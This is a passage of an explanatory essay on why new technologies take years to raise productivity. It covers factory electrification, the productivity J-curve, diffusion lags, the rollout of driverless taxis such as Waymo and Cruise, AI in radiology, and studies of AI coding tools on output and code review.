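Unit drive also needed more motors and wiring. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor only had to handle the average load of several machines, plus a margin. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity. Owners could save on shafts, belts and roof supports, but unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive.

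At first, most factories with motors also had to generate their own electricity. In 1909, 64% of their motor capacity ran on power produced on site. By 1919, 57% ran on power from electric utilities, which had built large steam turbines and connected small networks. David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms. The lower price alone probably did not change many decisions, since halving an energy bill that made up 3% of total costs would save only 1.5% of those costs. Access to a utility may have mattered more, because it let a small firm open an electric factory without building a power plant.

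Managers also had to learn how to use the motors. Until the 1890s, most saw electricity as a way to bring power to a factory and gave little thought to distributing it inside. Devine notes that the gains from unit drive were not automatic. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

### Why an owner might wait

An owner who has already paid for a factory compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old shaft-driven factory costs $100 to run for each batch of goods, while an electric one would cost $80 to run plus $30 for the building and machines. Switching would raise the owner's cost from $100 to $110 a batch, so waiting is rational even though the electric factory is cheaper to run. A newcomer without a factory should choose electricity if the building and machines for a shaft-driven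 factory would cost more than $10 a batch.

If better tools and layouts later cut the electric factory's running cost to $65, its full cost falls to $95, and the owner of the old factory should switch too. Waiting can also avoid the expense of changing the factory twice. A firm that rebuilt around group drive in 1900 might have had to rearrange its factory again for unit drive twenty years later.

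The pattern of adoption fits this account. Devine reports that utilities sold less to manufacturers with their own generators than to firms building new factories, because few owners would write off working equipment early. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962. In the United States, high investment in the 1920s gave many firms a reason to build new plants. Many small workshops in Japan had never had steam engines to replace, and small motors let them mechanise for the first time. According to a history of Japanese industry that David and Wright cite, the switch to electric power was more complete in Japan by 1930 than in the United States, although the technology came from abroad.

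### How much of the surge came from electricity

The timing of the surge does not closely match the growth in electricity's share of factory power. That share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by 12% in the earlier decade and 72% in the later one. If each newly electrified factory produced 25% more, in line with the reports of 1901, and a factory's share of power roughly matched its share of output, electrification would have raised total output by only about 6% in the 1920s. Either unit drive brought much larger gains than this, including in factories that already had motors, or other changes caused most of the surge.

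David and Wright acknowledge several other changes. Ford's moving assembly line spread quickly in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it afterwards. Hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade before, so employers had more reason to select workers carefully and keep them. David and Wright think these changes and the new factories reinforced each other, which makes it hard to measure electricity's separate contribution.

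Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, doubt that electricity had any general effect of this kind. They compared electricity use and productivity in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no boost common to all five countries. Across 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935, they found at most a moderate link between electricity use and output per worker. Five years in the middle of a depression is a short period for detecting gains that may depend on new buildings, but the country comparison does not have this weakness.

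The two pairs of researchers also disagree about Britain. David and Wright say that British manufacturers had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou measure electricity use per worker and find that by the mid-1930s the other four countries had reached only the American level of 1920. Both could be right if British firms had put motors on most of their machines but used less power per worker. According to Ristuccia and Solomou, British firms' electricity cost about 50% more. Growth in total factor productivity in British manufacturing rose after the war, from 0.6% a year to 1.9%, but this was far below the American rate.

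Some newer research finds that factories benefited from electricity sooner than David's account implies. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used data on American industries by county from 1890 to 1940. It reasoned that if electricity raised productivity, the largest gains should have come in industries that already used a lot of energy and were in counties close to early hydroelectric plants. It found that gains in output per worker were rapid and long-lasting, and that firms soon invested more and reorganised. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to the others.

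Individual factories can make rapid gains while the national figures grow slowly. Between 1899 and 1909, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 25%. If switching immediately raised a factory's output by 25%, total output would have risen by about 5% over the decade, or 0.5% a year, which is easy to miss in national statistics. Much of the delay before 1920 may therefore have come from how few factories had switched, and less from how long each one took to learn.

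### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, David's article suggested that businesses might need more time. American productivity growth rose sharply in the second half of the 1990s but slowed again after about 2004. The factory surge of the 1920s was larger and fit David's argument better.

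In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts compared how much steam contributed to growth in Britain with how much electricity and information technology contributed in the United States. He concluded that information technology had already contributed a relatively large amount before 1995, and that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, offer another explanation, based on how statisticians measure output. A firm that installs computers also has to redesign its work, train people and develop new products. National accounts miss much of this investment. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to reorganising the business. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, although those ten workers are creating something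 valuable. If all 100 then return to production and make 110 units with the new system, measured productivity rises by 22%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

Their adjusted measure of total factor productivity for the United States was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software had the largest effect, while AI-related investment had a small but growing one. The widening gap implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, and that, on balance, the later phase of overstated growth had not begun by 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark.

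Since nobody records most of this investment directly, the estimates depend heavily on a model. A dip in measured productivity also does not show that a rise will follow, because money wasted on a useless system lowers measured productivity in the same way as money spent on a successful reorganisation. The two may be hard to tell apart for years.

### How long countries take to adopt new technologies

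Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimated a similar average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, estimated 41 years for 31 technologies.

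The lags varied widely around the average. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave an average lag of 47 years, and an article quoted by the Foresight Institute reports a standard deviation of 39 years. War and decolonisation also affected the record. Japan's use of motorised merchant ships, for example, fell sharply in the Second World War because the United States sank most of them.

Newer technologies have spread faster. According to the same article, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. At that rate, the lag would reach zero for technologies invented about 110 years after the average one in the sample, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that countries' levels of use have converged three times faster for technologies developed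 since 1925 than for earlier ones.

These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, but most firms there may not use it until much later. Engineers first ran a motor from a generator in 1873, and American factories began to use motors about ten years later. Another 36 years passed before electricity supplied half the power for their machines.

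## Driverless cars: from demonstration to daily service

A driverless car uses cameras, radar and often laser scanners to track its surroundings, and software to steer, accelerate and brake. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, held public contests that convinced many engineers that such cars were possible. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about seven miles along a desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles completed 132 miles with nobody on board. Two years later, six finished a course of about 60 miles on the streets of a closed air force base, where they had to obey traffic laws among other moving cars.

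Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 13 years after the second successful contest. American factories took much longer than that to electrify, but car and technology executives had promised driverless cars far sooner.

### Promises made between 2012 and 2019

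| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened its Phoenix service about three years late |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, when people still drove almost all its passengers |
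| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise will run a commercial service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM closed the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis (driverless taxis) will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

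Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none as fulfilled. He collected the list to illustrate the hype of the period, so it is not a random sample. He also applies a strict standard, under which a taxi that can call a remote employee for help is not driverless. By a looser standard, Google and GM were each about three years late.

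### What a service needs besides a good driver

A car can drive well almost all the time and still be unfit for a taxi service, because a large fleet encounters rare situations constantly. Suppose the software fails to interpret a situation once every 10,000 miles. A test car that covers 100 miles a day would have this failure about once every three months. A fleet that covers 2.5 million miles a week would have it 250 times a week, often with a passenger on board.

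Waymo's recalls include examples of these situations. The company owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, so a recall seldom takes them off the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off before it had switched off its flashing lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars on faster roads that would slow down for a flooded lane but might not stop. In another recall, a Waymo obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

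Safety is also hard to prove. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. If r is the number of deaths per mile, then

chance of no deaths in n miles = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), where r is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a test without a death must be long enough to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement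 would rise to about 435 million miles.

A company therefore can't complete this proof with a test fleet before it opens, but a large service can produce the miles fairly quickly. At 500,000 rides a week, and assuming five miles a ride, the rides would total 275 million miles in about two years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate much sooner. Each major software update weakens the evidence, however, because some of the miles were driven with software no longer in use. The national death rate is also an imperfect standard for taxis that mostly use city streets.

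A robotaxi company needs detailed maps too, and it usually sends out cars with human drivers before it opens a new area. Brooks saw Waymos with drivers between San Francisco and San Jose throughout 2025, before Waymo announced driverless operation across the 260 square miles between the two cities in November. A robotaxi company also needs state permits and enough insurance to cover its software's mistakes, which may affect every car in the fleet.

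Workers at depots clean the cars and plug them in. Other workers do jobs that used to fall to the taxi driver. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars on the road. Customer agents talk to passengers, remote operators give the cars instructions such as turning left instead of right, and gig workers go out to solve physical problems. Waymo pays about $20 for a small job, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

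These workers add to the cost of each ride, and Brooks expects profitability to depend on how often the cars need them. The labour cost per car is a twentieth of an operator's wage if one remote operator can look after 20 cars, but half a wage if the operator can handle only two. The company must also pay for cleaning, repairs and sensors. The companies do not publish how often their cars need help. Brooks reports a belief that it happens every few miles, but outsiders cannot check this without the companies' figures.

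### Cruise's accident and closure

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is often sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because the software had not recognised that she was underneath.

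California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise made matters worse by being, in Brooks's words, "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems, including this one. GM halted the service nationwide in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

The accident exposed a gap in Cruise's software, and the company's service was shut down because regulators lost trust in it. Neither problem shows that a driverless service was impossible in 2023, and Waymo kept operating in San Francisco under the same state regulators. Still, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics felt vindicated once the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets.

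### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. California drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. But many of them stopped at intersections, some in the middle, and blocked the traffic behind them.

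Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation, which Brooks quotes at length. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but at some they sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to park.

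Waymo does not publish its staffing, but invented figures can show how quickly such a system fails. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, each needs help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is 500 minutes of work an hour, which nine operators can just about handle. A cautious company might employ 20. Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the cars would make 6,000 requests an hour, enough work for 100 operators. Twenty operators can answer only 1,200, so each car gets an answer about once every 50 minutes and spends 40 of those minutes waiting.

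Remote operators became the bottleneck because the cars all needed them at the same time. A company saves money by sharing a few operators among many cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. A thousand human taxi drivers would have avoided this bottleneck, because each could have decided when to cross.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It planned to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue next time, but it removes a human check. Brooks suspects the check was a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before expanding. He also worries about an earthquake, which could disable the mobile network and give the human helpers more urgent things to do. More traffic jams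 followed on 4 July 2026, when crowds drove to see the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has grown quickly despite these problems. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Rides therefore doubled at least every nine months on average. The company does not publish its fleet size by city, but its announcements and recalls give totals.

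| Date | Vehicles | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,500 | Company announcement |
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Recall over school buses |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Recall over construction zones, fifth-generation system only |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Recalls covering the fifth and sixth generations |

The June figure is from NHTSA (2026), and the November figure is from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. At 500,000 rides a week, a fleet of 4,488 cars would average about 16 rides per car each day.

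To keep growing, Waymo needs cars as well as permits. In 2025 it stopped taking deliveries from Jaguar and arranged to build 2,000 more of the same model in Arizona with the supplier Magna. It also planned to build a new vehicle, designed with the Chinese company Geely, whose sensors clean themselves. Waymo's target, according to an InsideEVs headline, is 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times its November 2026 fleet.

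Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). By November, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counted 15. The service still has important limits. *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (KSAT, 2026) describes a ride to the airport in San Antonio, where Waymos did not use freeways. The ride cost about $24, the same as an Uber, but took 31 minutes instead of roughly 15.

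Freeways have been especially difficult. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo resumed the rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

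On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that its corrections work. The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state.

Rivers reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have provided almost three million rides in that time, which works out to about one incident per 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride was higher, because only a minority of rides used freeways. Even so, very few engineers would see such a fault during ordinary testing. The regulator still considered it serious enough to close the freeways to Waymo, because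 people were working in those lanes.

Waymo's safety record looks much better when all crashes are counted. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per mile was falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as Waymo put more cars on the road. The percentages depend on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with, and the company has an interest in the result. Cars with a low average crash rate can still pose a particular danger to road workers, so the claims do not contradict the regulator's order.

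Software updates have not always fixed the faults that prompted them. In November 2026, NHTSA asked whether Waymo's 2025 update had stopped its cars from passing school buses. Most of the reported violations happened after the update, according to the Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

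Tesla's forecasts have continued to slip. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which implied about 60 cars. Tesla also hoped to serve six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 but, by Brooks's account, reached none of them. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the company had launched the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in Austin, and that NHTSA had opened an investigation a day later.

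Amazon's Zoox already uses vehicles without steering wheels in Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, but passengers had to apply first. Brooks found in mid-2026 that Zoox had expanded in San Francisco but still covered a much smaller area than Waymo. Uber, which wants to offer other companies' robotaxis through its app, plans to have 700 available by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027.

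China has several large operators, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu said its Apollo Go service exceeded 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about half the figure Waymo reported in 2026. Driverless taxis therefore do not depend on one company's technology or one country's rules.

### The wrong date or the wrong destination

Brin's forecast was wrong mainly about the date, since ordinary people in a growing number of cities can now order a driverless car. Zimmer and Musk also misjudged the scale. Musk expected Tesla alone to have over a million robotaxis by 2020, but five years after Lyft's deadline, the whole American industry has thousands.

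The product also changed. In the 2010s, people often imagined owning a driverless car that would take them anywhere while they slept. Tesla's customers paid for software on the understanding that their cars could later earn money as taxis. Companies have instead built fleets that they own and maintain, and they run them with remote staff in areas they have prepared. This makes the problem easier, because a company can choose which streets and weather its cars drive in and inspect every car daily. It also slows growth, because each new city needs preparation, depots and staff.

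Practical work of this kind explains only part of the delay. In 2017, no company's software could drive safely through a busy city without a person ready to take over, so companies would have missed their deadlines even with more depots or faster permits. The contests of 2005 and 2007 had tested only a small part of what a driverless taxi must be able to do. Forecasters who extrapolated from them underestimated both the remaining technical work and the cost of building a service. In 2026, logistics matters more to how fast Waymo can grow, but the freeway ban shows that some gaps in capability remain.

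### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he explains that he was responding to hype, including claims that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. Many readers thought him very pessimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

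Most of Brooks's predictions have only an earliest date. He gave 2021 for a restricted driverless taxi service in one major American city, 2025 for services in ten, and 2028 for services in 50 of the 100 largest. This format favours a pessimist, because a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given year. Predictions that also have a latest date are a harder test. For example, Brooks expected a major city to reserve part of its area for driverless cars by 2031, and he now says this prediction is in grave danger. He was also too optimistic about electric cars. He thought they might reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027, but their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

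He did miss some fast progress, including the growth in Falcon 9 launches. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He does not count the prediction as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. His objection matters to an investor who wants to know how much labour the cars save, but it matters much less to a passenger, and from a passenger's point of view he was far too pessimistic. He also wrote in January 2026 that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab's launch that November does not yet refute this, because a launch may involve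 only a few cars.

Brooks's forecast about 50 cities is not yet settled. He declared it correct early, in the middle of 2026, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had reached about 15 by November, so it would now need slightly more than three times as many cities to reach 50. InsideEVs reports plans for just over a dozen more in the coming months, which would bring the total to nearly 30. Brooks will probably be right about the date, though by a smaller margin than he expected.

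## AI in radiology and office work: tests passed before jobs changed

A driverless taxi service needs vehicles, depots and people to close doors that passengers leave open. Software that interprets medical scans needs much less, because hospitals already store scans as digital files and a program can classify one in under a second. Radiology therefore looked like a profession AI could change quickly.

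In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the neural-network technique behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding "It might be 10 years", which made 2026 his outer limit. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosing images from his advice about training. Hinton was an expert on the first subject, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals, insurers and regulators would respond.

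### Ten years of approvals and hiring

Part of the prediction came true quickly. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the US market had 25 AI radiology devices in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 253 more in the latest year.

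Meanwhile, hospitals kept hiring. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists' average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. Mousa puts it at $520,000, which is close to the 2024 average implied by that rise and 48% above the 2015 average. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and a fifth of the vacancies had been open for more than 60 days.

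These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. Demand for scans rose because Americans grew older and more of them had health insurance. Hospitals might have hired even more people without AI. But pay probably would not have risen 9% in a year if software were replacing radiologists on a large scale.

Approval also doesn't mean that a tool is widely used. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun to pilot or deploy AI, only 19% reported a high degree of success. But some tools clearly help. A Mayo radiologist saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with software she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

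### From the test set to the hospital

Most approved models answer one question about one type of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Developers need many labelled examples, so they concentrate on common conditions.

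A radiology model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital, which may use different equipment or record its data differently. Among models whose developers disclosed the number of test sites in 2024, 38% had results from only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses out of their training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

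Even a tool that remains equally accurate can be much less useful in a clinic than in a test, because few of the patients have the disease. Let s be the share of diseased patients whom the tool flags, c the share of healthy patients whom it clears, and p the share of all patients who have the disease. Then

share of flags that are correct = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Suppose an AI tool correctly flags 90% of scans that show cancer and wrongly flags 10% of scans that don't. If half the scans in a test show cancer, 90% of the flags are correct. If only 5 in every 1,000 scans show cancer, as might happen in routine screening, about 4% of the flags are correct, and someone has to check about 22 false alarms for each cancer the tool finds.

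Older software for reading mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer, did well in trials, and the FDA approved it in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, paid radiologists $7 more for each screening mammogram if they used the software. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Some radiologists seem to have treated a scan without a computer prompt as safe. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used the software identified barely half of the cancers, while those who read the same films without it found 68%. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Clinics had adopted the software quickly because an insurer paid for it, even though it did little for patients.

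Payment rules now discourage full automation. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA also demands much more evidence for software that works without a doctor, including proof that it will reject scans it cannot handle. IDx-DR, one of the few products to pass, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with that damage, and it refers patients to a specialist if the image is poor. A company that retrains an approved model needs new approval, so products lag behind the best research.

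Malpractice insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients, and some policies exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. To address this, IDx-DR's maker agreed to cover a clinic's losses from the software's errors, as long as the clinic follows the instructions.

Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors and teach. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. By Amdahl's law, software that made interpretation instantaneous would let them do at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times, as much work. But some radiologists work remotely and do little except read scans. If reading takes 90% of their time, the same formula allows a tenfold increase, so the other duties cannot explain why hospitals still need them. The software's weak performance and the rules on payment and liability are better explanations.

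Faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Hospitals across the United States made the same change in the early 2000s, and the number of scans per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that case loads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

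### Hinton's revised forecast

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most medical images together, and radiologists to become far more efficient. An opinion article, AuntMinnie's *The John Henry generation*, reports that in 2023 he said he was "off by a factor of two", which would move his predicted date to about 2026.

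Hinton's forecast is easier to defend if it is limited to image analysis, but his advice to stop training radiologists is not. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a doctor who ignored him and began training in 2016 would have qualified during a labour shortage.

Some hospital managers think AI is ready now. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. If he is right, regulation is the main remaining obstacle. The evidence from new hospitals suggests otherwise. But most of that evidence concerns narrow tools, and Mousa accepts that models trained for many tasks may cover more of radiologists' work.

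Gans finds it reassuring for other workers that radiologists kept their jobs, because few jobs had looked so exposed to AI. But few other workers are protected by insurers that require a licensed professional to do the work. Programmers have no such protection, so their work is a better guide to what happens when employers are free to reorganise.

### More code, but few more releases

A programmer saves a group of related changes as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, the programmer submits it to colleagues as a "pull request", which they can check and merge into the main program. The team eventually packages the program as a release for users.

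In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where teams store and share code. They studied software that completes lines as a programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out an assigned task alone. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI. The table gives the combined effect of the three kinds of tool.

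| Stage of work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The economists attribute this pattern to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. A simple case shows how restrictive this is. If two inputs count equally and only one increases, total output rises by a factor of

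(½·A⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where A is the increase in that input. If A is 2.8, output rises by a factor of 1.24. Even if A were infinite, the factor would be only 1.26. The economists' model has several stages, so this illustrates their result but does not reproduce it.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes an update every month may put more into each one without releasing more often. The economists therefore looked at four large marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data do not cover software that companies write for themselves, where programmers may have made larger gains.

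### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

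The average number of pull requests that active developers submitted each month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for events that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use, but its size remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

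Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. The company's conditions were unusually favourable, with no limit on spending per developer, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. Even there, the gain was 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, too small to distinguish from no effect. Developers gained most where they did not have to work around an old design, as did factory owners who replaced steam with electricity.

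Human code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It responded by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share on which people left written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the number of such pull requests was still about 1.7 times what it had been, slightly more than the growth in reviewers.

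There is no obvious sign that developers padded the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But neither measure would detect faults that appear months later, or code that nobody needed. The company's target also concerned an intermediate stage of production. Demirer and colleagues found that pull requests rose even more, to 2.5 times their previous level, while releases rose 30%.

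### How much people use AI

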